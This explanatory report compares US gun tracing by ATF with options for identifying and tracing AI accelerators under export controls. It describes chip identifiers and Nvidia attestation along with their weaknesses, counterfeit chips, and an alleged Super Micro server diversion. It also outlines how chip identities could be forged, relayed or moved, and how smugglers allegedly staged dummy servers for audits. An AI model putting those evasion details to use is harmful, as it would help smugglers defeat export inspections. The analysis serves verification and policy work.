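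Rich countries have trouble with their data too. SEESAC, a UN-backed center for small arms control in southeastern Europe, collects figures on weapons seized in the European Union and traced to the Western Balkans. An extract from its *Regional KPI 5 Report* has no figures for Germany, Italy, Finland or Ireland, and Estonia was still extracting its own. According to the entry for France, neither the interior ministry nor the customs service can export the required data. France helped launch the marking and tracing effort in 2000 and, as an EU member, supported a treaty, so neither lack of interest nor the Instrument's legal form is likely to explain its missing data.

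Unwillingness to share information is harder to measure, because a state that has no data and one that hides its data may submit the same blank form. Of the 153 states that reported on the Programme of Action between 2014 and 2024, 47 said they collected information on diversion linked to international transfers, and only four described it in any detail. Giezendanner and colleagues find that some governments report little because they don't collect the information systematically, while others consider it too sensitive for a public report.

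A treaty would probably not have removed this reluctance. The Small Arms Survey records broad support during the talks for letting states refuse trace requests on national security grounds. Many delegations feared that other governments would use trace requests for political ends. They would have wanted the same exceptions in a treaty, and a government could then have legally withheld an answer on those grounds.

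## How does the United States trace more than 600,000 guns a year without a central register?

Unlike states tracing guns through the International Tracing Instrument, a government tracing a gun within its own borders can compel whoever holds the records to answer. The United States, which opposed a tracing treaty in 2005, has had a compulsory system at home for decades. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires makers and importers to put a serial number on every gun. It also requires every licensed gun business to record where it got each gun and who took it next, and the businesses keep these records themselves. In 1972 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that licenses these businesses, set up the National Tracing Center to trace individual guns through their records.

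ATF's National Tracing Center received 654,879 trace requests in the year to September 2025, according to the agency's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*. It is the country's only facility for tracing crime guns, and it may trace a gun only for a law enforcement agency investigating a crime.

### From the police to the first buyer

A trace starts when police find a gun and send ATF's National Tracing Center (NTC) the gun's maker, model, caliber and serial number, along with where they found it and who had it. ATF's *NTC Trace Request* estimates that this takes an officer six minutes. About 96 percent of requests arrive electronically, mostly through eTrace, a free website that ATF launched in 2003. More than 10,000 agencies use eTrace, including some in 52 foreign countries, according to ATF's *eTrace Fact Sheet* (2025). Officers can also use it to search their agency's earlier traces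 and, if their agency shares its data, those of other participating agencies in their state, which can expose a buyer whose guns keep turning up in different towns.

The center first checks whether the description fits a real gun. Police misidentify about 30 percent of guns, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023), but staff can correct most errors. A computer then checks the gun against the center's existing records, such as earlier traces and dealers' reports of thefts. Dealers must also report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days, and a match with one of these reports gives the center the buyer's name at once. These reports helped complete about 7 percent of traces in 2021. ATF keeps the buyers' names for only two years unless a trace links the gun to a criminal investigation.

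If nothing matches, the center contacts the maker, or the importer if the gun is foreign. The maker looks up which wholesaler bought the gun, and the wholesaler looks up which shop bought it next. The shop then finds the form the buyer filled in, which has the buyer's name and address. Each business must answer within 24 hours. The center has to contact the businesses in order, since it learns whom to ask next only from the previous answer.

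Many large makers and wholesalers no longer answer trace requests by hand because they have joined NTC Connect, a voluntary program. The center enters a serial number on a secure website and gets back the company's sales record for that gun. The rest of the data stays with the company. The center used NTC Connect more than 310,000 times in 2021. ATF is also introducing FFL DIRECT, a service that will let a company's own computers receive and answer requests automatically.

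### Why the trail usually ends at a shop

Federal law generally doesn't require private owners to keep records when they sell a gun, so most traces end with the first retail buyer.

The exception is a gun that comes back to a licensed dealer, for instance because its owner pawned it, as ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* (2023) explains. That dealer must record the gun and its next buyer. But the center follows the chain from the factory, so it won't know about this second dealer without separate information. ATF therefore requires some dealers to send it lists of the used guns they acquire, without the names of buyers. The rule applies to dealers that had at least 25 guns traced to them in the previous year that were recovered within three years of their sale. ATF's program for identifying resold guns helped complete nearly 6 percent of traces in 2021.

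A successful American trace can therefore stop well before the point where the gun became illicit, although tracing under the Instrument is meant to reach that point. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* compares buyers with the people found with the guns in 2022 and 2023. They were the same person in about 13 percent of cases and different people in 56 percent, and no possessor was known in the rest. The buyer may have sold the gun lawfully, had it stolen or bought it for someone else.

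Even so, the name of the first buyer can help police find a suspect quickly. In July 2022 a gunman killed seven people and injured nearly 50 at an Independence Day parade in Highland Park, Illinois, and left his gun at the scene. An urgent trace identified the original buyer, who had been unknown to investigators, and the authorities arrested him within hours (ATF 2026). He is now serving a life sentence. After a mass shooting in Los Angeles County in January 2023, a search for the gun in California's own system found nothing, but ATF's trace led to a suspect and to his vehicle, which police located the next day.

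ATF chose these cases to show that tracing works, and in both the buyer was also the suspect, which is unusual. Urgent requests made up only about 1 percent of all requests from 2017 to 2021. The center works around the clock and aims to finish urgent traces within 24 hours. It keeps after-hours contact details for gun businesses.

### The ban on a register

The center works this way partly because Congress has forbidden a national register of most guns. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024) lists four laws that prevent one, two of which mainly restrict ATF. Since fiscal 1979, Congress has barred the agency from spending money on centralizing the records of gun businesses. Congress first imposed the ban to block a Carter administration plan that would have required dealers to report their sales every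 quarter, and made it permanent in 2012. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 prohibits any new rule that would transfer these records to a government facility or set up a system for registering guns, owners or sales.

The other two laws apply to the background checks that the FBI runs before a dealer can sell a gun. They bar the FBI from using the checks to build a register and require it to destroy identifying information about approved buyers within 24 hours. The United States does, however, keep a central register of machine guns, silencers and some other weapons that Congress considers especially dangerous.

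Supporters of the ban fear that a register would lead to confiscation. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, published by the gun-control group Everytown, considers this fear unfounded. Much of the current argument is about the records of dealers that have closed. The 1968 act requires a dealer that closes without a successor to send its records to ATF within 30 days, so the government now has a central archive of them. By June 2025 it contained about 1.3 billion images, according to ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), and some 6.8 million more records were arriving each month.

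ATF stores these records as images, and its computers are not allowed to search them by a person's name or read their text. Staff can look up images by a dealer's license number, a gun's serial number and some other details, but they have to retrieve the records manually. Congress's audit office examined the system in 2016 and found that it complied with the bans, but found problems with some of ATF's other systems. Modern software could presumably turn the images into a searchable list of buyers easily, so the main obstacle to a register is probably the law.

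The center depends on this archive, and used records from closed dealers in 46 percent of the trace requests it received in 2022 and 2023. But it has had trouble processing the records as fast as they arrive. In 2021 it received more than 65 million pages and processed 46 million, leaving a backlog of 47 million.

In May 2026 ATF proposed discarding closed dealers' records 20 or 30 years after receiving them, and letting open businesses discard most of theirs at the same age. The agency wants to reduce costs and ease fears of a register. Manufacturers would still have to keep production records permanently, so either period would meet the Instrument's minimums.

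ATF argues that old records are becoming less useful, because the share of successful traces that needed a record more than 20 years old fell from 25 percent in fiscal 2015 to 11 percent in 2024. But Parsons points out that the number of such traces is still large, having fallen only from about 55,000 to 50,000 while the total more than doubled.

ATF estimates that all of these roughly 50,000 traces would have failed in 2024 under a 20-year limit. This is probably too high, at least for the early years of the new rule, because nearly all of the traces used closed dealers' records, and the 20 years for those would start when ATF received them, not when the dealer sold the gun. If a dealer closed in 2015, its record of a 1995 sale would stay in the archive until 2035. The dispute was still going on in November, when a gun-rights website covered a congressional hearing on the subject (Knighton,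 2026, *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning Facts*).

### How often traces succeed

In October 2026 ATF wrote that roughly 75 percent of trace requests produce a lead that police can use, but it didn't define a lead. It probably means that the trace identified a buyer. The center conducted 614,995 traces in fiscal 2024 and identified a buyer in 464,325 of them, or 75.5 percent. In fiscal 2025 it identified a buyer in 477,401 traces, or 73 percent of the requests it received.

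ATF has also published higher figures. Of the guns that police recovered in the United States in 2023, it traced 80 percent to a buyer, but this leaves out guns found abroad. It reported completing 84 percent of all requests in 2021, but it counted a trace as complete once it had confirmed the maker or importer, even if it never found the buyer. None of these percentages measures how often a trace helped solve a crime.

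ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) explains why about 23 percent of trace requests from 2017 to 2021 did not lead to a buyer.

| Reason | Share of all requests |
|---|---|
| Police gave wrong or incomplete details of the gun | 7.2% |
| A gun business's record was missing | 5.0% |
| The gun was too old, often made before 1968 | 3.4% |
| The serial number was defaced or incomplete | 2.5% |
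| The trace led to a government agency, the police or the military | 1.3% |
| Other | 3.4% |

The traces that led to a government body at least established who had acquired the gun. Police errors are the most common cause of failure, even though staff correct most of the wrong descriptions they receive.

Missing records are the second largest cause, although the law requires every licensed business to keep them. ATF cannot check this often. It carried out 8,472 compliance inspections in fiscal 2025, when there were 127,739 active licensees, and at that rate inspecting them all would take about 15 years. Slightly more than half of the inspections found no violations. The most common violation, with 40,763 instances, was failing to keep an accurate, complete and timely record of guns acquired and sold.

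### The cost of asking

In replies to industry comments, ATF (2025) reported an average processing time of 9.3 days and an average of 3.5 licensees per successful trace, meaning one that reached an individual buyer. ATF did not explain whether the 9.3 days includes failed or urgent traces, but the figure is consistent with the average of seven to ten days it gives elsewhere for routine ones.

The replies partly concerned a trade group's request to give businesses five business days, instead of 24 hours, to answer routine requests. ATF objected that traces could then take up to five times as long, which seems too pessimistic. Four more days for each of 3.5 licensees would add 14 days, raising the average to about 23 days, or two and a half times the present figure.

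The average of 3.5 licensees allows a rough estimate of how many records the center has to find in a year:

477,401 successful traces × 3.5 licensees ≈ 1.67 million records

The center can get some of these records without calling or emailing a dealer. In about 250,000 traces in 2025 it used closed dealers' records, so at least one record in each came from its own archive. If it also used NTC Connect about as often as in 2021, that would account for another 310,000 records. Staff at gun businesses would then have had to look up the remaining records, roughly 1.1 million, or about 4,400 per working day.

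The estimate assumes that the average of 3.5 applies to fiscal 2025 and that the center used only one archived record in each trace that needed the archive. Counting the work on failed traces would raise the total, but some traces skip part of the chain because the center already knows the buyer from a report of multiple sales. The center also combines requests to the same business, so it sends fewer separate messages than the number of records.

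Tracing is fairly cheap for the government. The center's staff fell from 418 in 2004 to 356 in 2021, while traces per employee rose from 620 to 1,540 a year. ATF values the time police spend filling in requests at $2.4 million a year, based on 510,000 requests. These figures don't include the time gun businesses spend answering the center, or the much larger effort of recording every sale in case the gun is traced later.

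### What changes when every unit counts

Americans own roughly 400 million guns, and each year the center receives trace requests for about one in 600 of them. Dealers have to record every sale, but in most cases nobody outside the shop ever reads the entry. A few hundred people can trace guns using these scattered records because their workload depends on how many guns police find rather than how many Americans own.

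Reconciliation of accelerators would not have this advantage, because it depends on complete lists, and the American figures give an idea of how much trouble missing entries could cause. Missing records stopped 5 percent of traces, and each chain had about 3.5 businesses, so roughly 1.4 percent of the records were probably missing. Suppose an importer of 10,000 accelerators fails to record its goods at the same rate, and smugglers have diverted 60 of them. About 200 numbers on the exporter's list would then have no match, and investigators would have to look into all of them to find the 60, because the other 140 or so would belong to accelerators that are where they should be. Companies that handle accelerators may well keep better records than gun shops do, since the goods are far more expensive and the records are mostly electronic, but the diverted share could also be much smaller than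 in this example.

If a million accelerators each passed through an average of 3.5 companies, they would produce 3.5 million entries, about twice the number of records the tracing center has to find in a year. A computer can compare lists of that length quickly, so most of the cost would come from investigating mismatches. A system like NTC Connect in its present form would not reveal these mismatches, because it looks up only serial numbers that the center already has a reason to ask about.

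## What identifies a single AI chip or server today, and how hard is it to fake?

Before anyone can match lists of accelerators, each accelerator needs an identifier that an inspector can read and a smuggler cannot easily copy. Current accelerators and servers have several identifiers. Anyone can read or reprint the printed labels on the outside. A secret key inside the chip is very hard to copy but works only when the chip is running. The most detailed public information is about Nvidia, whose graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators.

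### Labels on the outside

A server's carton normally has a printed label with the model, a serial number assigned by the server maker, and a bar code. A customs officer can scan the bar code in seconds without opening the carton. But anybody with a label printer can copy the label, and it shows only what somebody claims to have packed.

The server maker also assigns a serial number to the server's metal case, or chassis, and usually prints it on a sticker. An inspector can read it with the power off once the server is out of its carton. Moving the sticker to another machine takes little skill, and smugglers have done it. Even a genuine chassis number is weak evidence about the accelerators inside, because a technician can remove all eight without changing the number.

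The packages of electronic chips also usually carry marks such as a part number, a lot or date code, the maker and the country of manufacture (Ahmed, Bepary and colleagues, 2022). A lot or date code covers a whole batch, like the lot numbers on ammunition, so it can't identify a single chip. Criminals also replace these marks to pass one chip off as another, a fraud known as remarking. *Quantifiable Assurance*, the 2022 paper, gives the example of a seller who marks an ordinary chip as one built for space and charges more for it. A smuggler of accelerators would more likely do the opposite and mark a controlled chip as an uncontrolled one.

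### The serial number on the board

An accelerator's serial number usually means the number of the board, the module or card on which the package sits. On an H100 card, it is on a sticker near the metal bracket, along with a bar code, according to instructions from Nvidia (2023). The position varies between models, but Nvidia says the number is always printed and visible on the GPU. An inspector can read it without powering on the board, but generally has to open the case once the board is in a server.

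Software can read the same number without anyone opening the machine. Nvidia's driver comes with a program called nvidia-smi, which lists the serial numbers of all the GPUs in a running server. According to Nvidia's manual, each number matches the printed one. If the two differ, an inspector has reason to suspect that somebody moved the sticker. To pass both checks, a forger would also have to change the stored number, which takes more skill than printing a sticker. That number is presumably in the small permanent memory that Nvidia puts on each board for configuration data.

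Many servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for running the machine remotely. Controllers from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo can show GPU serial numbers on a web page, although Nvidia warns that some servers have no controller and some controllers can't list these numbers. Newer controllers may support Redfish, a standard interface that returns the numbers in a form other software can process. A data center could use Redfish to list thousands of accelerators without inspecting them in person. The list may still have gaps, as in one of Nvidia's sample outputs, where the chassis serial number is blank.

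A board's serial number does not always identify a single accelerator, because several GPUs on the same board may share it. Users in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, also noticed that nvidia-smi seemed to report no serial number for GeForce gaming cards, which many different companies build around Nvidia's chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions customers who bought large numbers of these cards and connected them to train AI models, in breach of Nvidia's terms.

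### Identifiers that only software can read

Nvidia also gives each GPU a universally unique identifier (UUID), which does not appear on any label. Recent versions of nvidia-smi show a second, 64-bit number for each device. Both identify the GPU itself, so they can distinguish two GPUs that share a board serial number. A customs officer with a crate of new modules can't read either identifier until the modules have power, a host computer and a driver.

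Nvidia's manual calls the serial number and the UUID "immutable", which presumably means that no ordinary command can change them. But a dishonest owner may not need to change them, because the owner controls the computer that displays them and could alter its software to show different ones. An inspector can make this harder by starting the server with trusted software, but the owner would still control some of the machine's built-in software.

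### The number in the silicon

An electronic chip ID (ECID) is a number that the chip factory writes permanently into each die while testing the wafer, before packaging. The blogger nacicankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that an ECID typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's leading chips, could use this to trace a faulty chip to its exact position on a particular wafer. nacicankaya infers that TSMC uses ECIDs or something equivalent and has kept a record of them, which is plausible, but cites no confirmation from TSMC.

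An inspector reads an ECID by connecting an adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board. The chip needs power but no operating system, and the package can stay closed. This is probably harder than it sounds, because the inspector has to reach the pins on every module, and makers often lock the test connections on finished products, so the maker might have to help.

An ECID is hard to forge because the factory stores it in tiny fuses. Each fuse represents one binary digit, and blowing it permanently changes the digit from 0 to 1. A forger could turn 0101 into 0111 or 1101, for example, but not into 0011, because that would require changing a 1 back to a 0. A forger could therefore spoil an ECID fairly easily, but could rarely turn it into the number of another real chip.

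Writing an arbitrary number would require opening the package and rebuilding parts of the circuit with a focused ion beam, one chip at a time. A laboratory could then look for signs that the package had been opened and resealed. nacicankaya suggests searching for traces of acid, but found no published test of that method for detecting tampering.

Anyone who has read an ECID once can copy it, though, and a device placed between the chip and the inspector could repeat it. To rule this out, the chip must pass a test that a device with only a copy of the ECID would fail.

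### How attestation works

In attestation, a powered-on chip uses a built-in secret key to prove its identity cryptographically. Nvidia has offered this for its data-center GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It developed the feature to let cloud customers check that they were sending private data to a genuine GPU, not to track chips.

The method uses pairs of mathematically linked keys. The private key stays in the chip and produces signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them:

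signature = Sign(private key, message)

Check(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid

The scheme depends on nobody being able to work out the private key from the public one. The chip also needs a certificate, a signed file confirming that a public key belongs to a particular device. Without one, a forger could generate a new pair of keys and present it as Nvidia's.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100 by intercepting messages between the GPU and its software. During manufacture, the factory burns a unique device identity key into fuses that only a security processor inside the GPU can read. Five certificates connect this key to Nvidia:

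| Certificate | What it confirms |
|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia's own top-level key, which signs its own certificate |
| Model | The key for a GPU model |
| Provisioner | The key that Nvidia uses to certify individual GPUs |
| Device identity | The key burned into this GPU |
| Attestation | The key with which this GPU signs its reports |

The GPU calculates the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. It then uses the device identity key to sign the certificate for the attestation key. A check works as follows:

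1. The verifier, a program that checks the GPU, collects the five certificates. It replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy, in case the owner's software has supplied a false one.
2. It checks the signatures on the certificates up to the root and asks an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
3. It sends the GPU a new random number as a challenge.
4. The GPU includes this number in a report on its firmware and settings and signs the report with the attestation key.
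5. The verifier checks the signature with the public key from the attestation certificate and makes sure the random number is the one it sent. A recording of an earlier answer would fail because it would contain a different number.
6. The verifier compares the measurements in the report with the values that Nvidia has published for approved firmware.

If every step succeeds, a genuine Nvidia GPU with this key has just answered the challenge. Someone who knows all the GPU's serial numbers but doesn't have the key can't produce the same answer.

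### What attestation does not prove

Attestation does not show where the chip is or who owns it. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 entries for each GPU in the newest version of the result, including the model, firmware version, certificate status and a unique ID, but none for location or owner. An H100 smuggled into a forbidden data center would therefore pass. Nvidia could revoke its certificate if it learned of the smuggling, but the chip would still work for an owner who didn't need attestation.

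There is no entry for the board's serial number either, so an inspector comparing the result with an invoice or packing list needs another record that links the GPU's unique ID to the printed number. Nvidia may be the only company that can provide it.

A dishonest owner could forward the challenge over a network to a genuine GPU elsewhere and return its reply, so a valid reply doesn't prove that it came from the GPU in front of the inspector. An inspector on site can disconnect the server from outside networks first, and a remote verifier can time the reply to try to limit how far away the responding GPU could be.

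To fake the answer, an attacker would need the private key or a false certificate. Getting the key would probably require opening the package and probing the circuits inside. Nvidia does not claim to protect against sophisticated physical attacks like this, but Gu and colleagues consider them difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A successful attack would also yield only one chip's identity. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious about using such hardware to enforce rules, because the attacker might be a government, and they call for strong protection against tampering.

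Outsiders can't fully judge how well Nvidia protects the device key, because much of the system is secret. Gu and colleagues could not establish for certain which of two security processors in the GPU performs attestation. They found weaknesses, such as unencrypted information about commands passing between the server's main processor and the GPU, but these did not expose the key.

Stealing a key used to sign device certificates could do more damage than stealing a single device's key. Nvidia's guide to the certificates on its switch trays, which connect the GPUs in a rack, describes a separate issuing authority for each manufacturing facility (Nvidia). Anyone who obtained a facility's signing key could presumably create valid identities for devices that don't exist. Nvidia could revoke that facility's certificate, but doing so would also invalidate the certificates of genuine devices made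 there.

Attestation also requires every user to trust Nvidia, which a rival government might not want to do. Nvidia does not let other organizations supply certificates for the external security chips on its boards. But its ConnectX-9 network cards have spare slots for customers' certificates, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-center hardware, also allows certificates from organizations other than the device's maker. A cloud company could use such certificates to identify its own accelerators, and in principle an international inspectorate could use them too.

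### Recognizing a chip without its maker's help

A GPU may be recognizable without an assigned number or key. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each processing unit in a GPU took to fetch data from different parts of the memory. The small differences form a pattern, like a fingerprint. The pattern hardly changed on a gaming card run at full load for six hours, and later measurements had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first.

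Alpay and Alpay then had a program use the patterns of all 358 processing units in two GPUs to decide which GPU each unit belonged to. It was right every time. But the two GPUs were different models, so the test does not show that the method could tell one H100 from another, and they rely on earlier research for that claim. For a chip register, somebody would also have to measure every accelerator before it was sold. Like attestation, the method fails if the owner refuses to run the test.

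### AMD, Google and Huawei

AMD's software similarly reports serial numbers for both the accelerator chip and its board, according to a copy of the documentation hosted by Tessl. The chip's number is better for reconciliation because it should stay the same if the processor moves to a new board. AMD's own guide describes another number that identifies each GPU's physical slot in a multi-GPU server.

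Google and Huawei seem to have published much less about how to identify a single one of their accelerators, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. A Google engineer contributed to the Open Compute Project specification, along with engineers from AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom, but TPUs do not necessarily follow it. Google designs TPUs and runs most of them in its own data centers, so an inspector would depend on Google for both the maker's list and the end site's list.

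Huawei would presumably control the root certificate of any attestation scheme for its Ascend chips. That matters little for American export controls, since their purpose is to keep American technology out of China. But under an agreement covering both countries' chips, the United States would have to rely on Huawei's certificates, and China on Nvidia's.

### One rack and its parts

A large system has far more identifiers than it has accelerators. A GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 accelerators, each with two processor dies. If every accelerator has a UUID, a 64-bit device number, a device certificate and an ECID for each die, that makes 72 × 5 = 360 identifiers. The rack also has nine switch trays. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* shows six separate keys in each tray: one for the management controller, two for the main processor, one for a programmable chip and one for each of two switch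 chips. The trays add 9 × 6 = 54 identifiers, for a total of 414.

This leaves out the 36 main processors, all the boards and the network cards. According to Nvidia, a single BlueField-3 network card can have six network identifiers on its label. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 has as many accelerators and main processors as the older system. For its switch trays, Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists certificates that identify each tray as a whole unit, as well as the chips in it.

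All these identifiers can be genuine and still be useless for comparing two lists. If the exporter lists racks, customs lists servers and the data center lists UUIDs, no number will appear on two of the lists. A parent-child record solves this by stating which larger item contains each part. In an invented example, the entries for one accelerator might look like this:

| Item | Identifier | Contained in | Since |
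|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | R-2207 | Data center hall 3 | 9 May 2026 |
| Server | S-51884 | Rack R-2207, slot 12 | 20 April 2026 |
| Module | M-1650726 | Server S-51884, position 4 | 2 April 2026 |
| Package | Device certificate 7F3A | Module M-1650726 | Manufacture |
| Die 1 | Lot K81, wafer 14, column 6, row 9 | Package 7F3A | Manufacture |
| Die 2 | Lot K81, wafer 17, column 2, row 5 | Package 7F3A | Manufacture |

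With this record, customs could scan the number of rack R-2207 and get a list of the accelerators that should be in it. If a smuggler had put that number on a different rack, the modules inside would not match the list. The record needs dates because data centers replace faulty modules and move servers, and without dates a legitimate repair would look the same as a theft. The dies normally stay in their package for life, so their entries should never change.

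An inspector can also use the record to check how many chips should respond. A general attestation procedure from the Open Compute Project begins by determining which devices are present. In Nvidia's switch trays, a controller collects the signed reports, and the outside verifier communicates only with that controller. A controller that the owner had tampered with couldn't forge a missing chip's signature, but it might leave the chip off the list. An inspector who knows from the record that a rack should have 72 accelerators will notice if only 70 respond.

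The US standards agency NIST has tried a similar idea on ordinary computers. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype in which makers store a verifiable description of a computer's components inside the computer itself. The buyer compares this description with the components on delivery and can repeat the check later to find unauthorized swaps. The project used laptops, servers and hard drives from companies including Dell, HP and Seagate, but no AI accelerators. NIST warned that some of the tools were only proofs of concept and that users would find gaps.

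### Ranking the identifiers

The ranks below are rough judgements that assume an inspector is examining an eight-accelerator server on site with trusted software. If the inspector uses the owner's software instead, the numbers it reports are less reliable than the labels, because one change to that software could falsify thousands of numbers.

| Identifier | Power needed? | Ease of reading (1 = easiest) | Resistance to forgery (1 = strongest) | What a forger would need |
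|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton label | No | 1 | 6 | A label printer |
| Chassis label | No | 2 | 5 | A copied or moved sticker |
| Serial number and UUID in software | Yes | 3 | 3 | Control of the stored numbers or of the software that reads them |
| Board label | No | 4 | 4 | A copied or moved sticker inside the case |
| Device key with certificate | Yes | 5 | 1 | The chip's private key or a false certificate |
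| ECID | Yes | 6 | 2 | Ion-beam work on an opened chip, or a device that repeats another chip's number |

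## How are serial numbers removed, moved or forged, and what catches it?

Criminals have long tampered with the serial numbers on guns, mostly by removing or defacing them, which is called obliteration. Smugglers of accelerators can also move serial numbers, because many of the numbers on a server are on stickers that can be transferred to something else. In two recent American cases, prosecutors allege that smugglers moved or replaced labels so that what inspectors or customs officers saw would match the paperwork.

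### Erased numbers on guns

About 2.5 percent of the trace requests that ATF received from 2017 to 2021 failed because the serial number was defaced or incomplete. At the same rate, about 16,000 of the 654,879 requests in fiscal 2025 would have failed for this reason. The 2.5 percent figure is only a rough guide to how common obliteration is. It leaves out guns that ATF traced after a laboratory had restored the number, and police may not request a trace for a gun with no readable number. But some of the incomplete numbers may have nothing to do with tampering.

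Under US federal law, a person who knowingly possesses a gun with a removed or altered serial number can go to prison for up to five years if the gun has ever crossed a state or national border. Prosecutors don't have to show that this person removed or altered the number. A federal judge in West Virginia ruled in 2022 that the ban on possession violated the constitutional right to bear arms, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2024. The UN Firearms Protocol also requires its members to criminalize falsifying or illicitly removing a gun's marks.

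Laboratories can sometimes recover an erased serial number because stamping the digits into the frame with a steel die also distorts the metal underneath. The distortion goes deeper than the visible digits, so some of it may remain after they are gone. Distorted metal reacts to chemicals at a different rate from the metal around it, so when an examiner treats the cleaned surface, the digits may reappear for long enough to photograph. On steel, the examiner can also magnetize the part and apply fine magnetic particles, which tend to gather over the distorted areas. Laboratories generally try this method first because it leaves the surface intact.

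The chance of recovering a removed serial number depends on how much of the distorted layer is left, the material, and the marking method. Engraving and laser etching mostly remove metal instead of compressing it, so they leave less distortion to detect than stamping does. Numbers on plastic frames are even harder to recover. One laboratory's success rate is therefore a poor guide to another's, because the two may receive very different guns.

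A partial serial number may be enough to trace a gun. If a laboratory recovers five digits of a six-digit number, the maker has at most ten numbers to look up, and if it recovers four, at most 100. The gun's model and calibre may rule out most of these, since the maker may have used some of the numbers on guns of another model or calibre.

A printed sticker leaves no such trace in the metal under it, so a laboratory can't restore a server's number after somebody peels the sticker off. But the accelerators inside still have their stored numbers and secret keys, which an inspector can check if the machine is there and can be turned on.

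### Used chips sold as new

Electronics counterfeiters usually want a chip to pass for a newer or better one, and rarely want it to have no identity. Some take used chips from discarded equipment and sell them as new, which the industry calls recycling. Others re-mark the package with a false grade, date or maker's name. Many counterfeits are both recycled and re-marked.

In 2012, the US Senate's Armed Services Committee reported that its investigation of military suppliers had found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits from 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. The figures are old and cover only parts that someone suspected. The same year, Congress's audit office reported that it had bought 16 military-grade parts from online sellers and that none was legitimate. Sellers supplied chips for four of the orders even though the office had made up the part numbers.

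Inspectors usually begin by examining the package under a microscope for signs of resurfacing or reprinting. X-rays show whether the die and its connections look like those of a known genuine part, and electrical tests show whether the chip performs as a part with those markings should. Inspectors can also open the package and read the maker's marks on the die, but this generally makes the chip unsellable, so they open only a few from each batch. If a seller has mixed genuine and counterfeit chips, those few may all be genuine.

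Recycled chips are especially hard to catch because the die comes from the named maker. A worn chip can pass an electrical test and fail a year later. Attestation would not reveal wear either, because a used accelerator still has its original secret key. The buyer would notice the fraud only by comparing the chip's unique ID with the ID of the unit it ordered, or by finding an earlier owner in the records.

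Counterfeiters also do this with whole machines. The Department of Justice accused a dealer, Onur Aksoy, of importing modified, low-quality network devices from China and Hong Kong and selling them as new Cisco equipment. The fraud ran from about 2013 to 2022 and used counterfeit labels, stickers, boxes and documentation. Aksoy pleaded guilty in 2023. Matching numbers on a machine, its box and its papers are weak evidence that the machine is genuine, because one person may have printed all three.

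### The Super Micro replicas

The most detailed public account of moved serial numbers on AI servers comes from a criminal case in New York. On 19 March 2026, a court there unsealed an indictment against three men associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The prosecutors' account contained only allegations when they published it, and the charges against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

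The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang directed executives of an unnamed company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China without the required license. The controlled items named in the indictment were Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 processors and servers containing them, according to Freifeld (2026), *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

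The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, some of which may not have reached China. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Super Micro's compliance staff became concerned as the orders grew. They put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-center space for all its servers.

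The real servers had allegedly gone to China by the time the auditors wanted to see them. The defendants and their partners are accused of filling the buyer's storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical copies of Super Micro's products. During an audit in August 2025, the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). One auditor allegedly never looked at the servers. According to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT, Sun sent the auditor photographs and videos of the staged servers while the auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for.

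In December 2025 the US Commerce Department prepared its own post-shipment verification, an inspection to check whether exported goods are where they should be. The Department of Justice alleges that some of the same dummies were used again. It says Sun and another broker unpacked them, removed and attached labels and serial-number stickers on both the boxes and the dummies, and repacked them in Super Micro's boxes. The work required no tool more specialized than a household appliance. Surveillance cameras recorded it on 18 December. EconoTimes reports that the inspection took place the next day and that Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

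The Department of Justice's account does not make clear whether the stickers came from the real servers or were copies. A label designed to show removal can reveal that a sticker was moved, but it will not necessarily reveal a copy.

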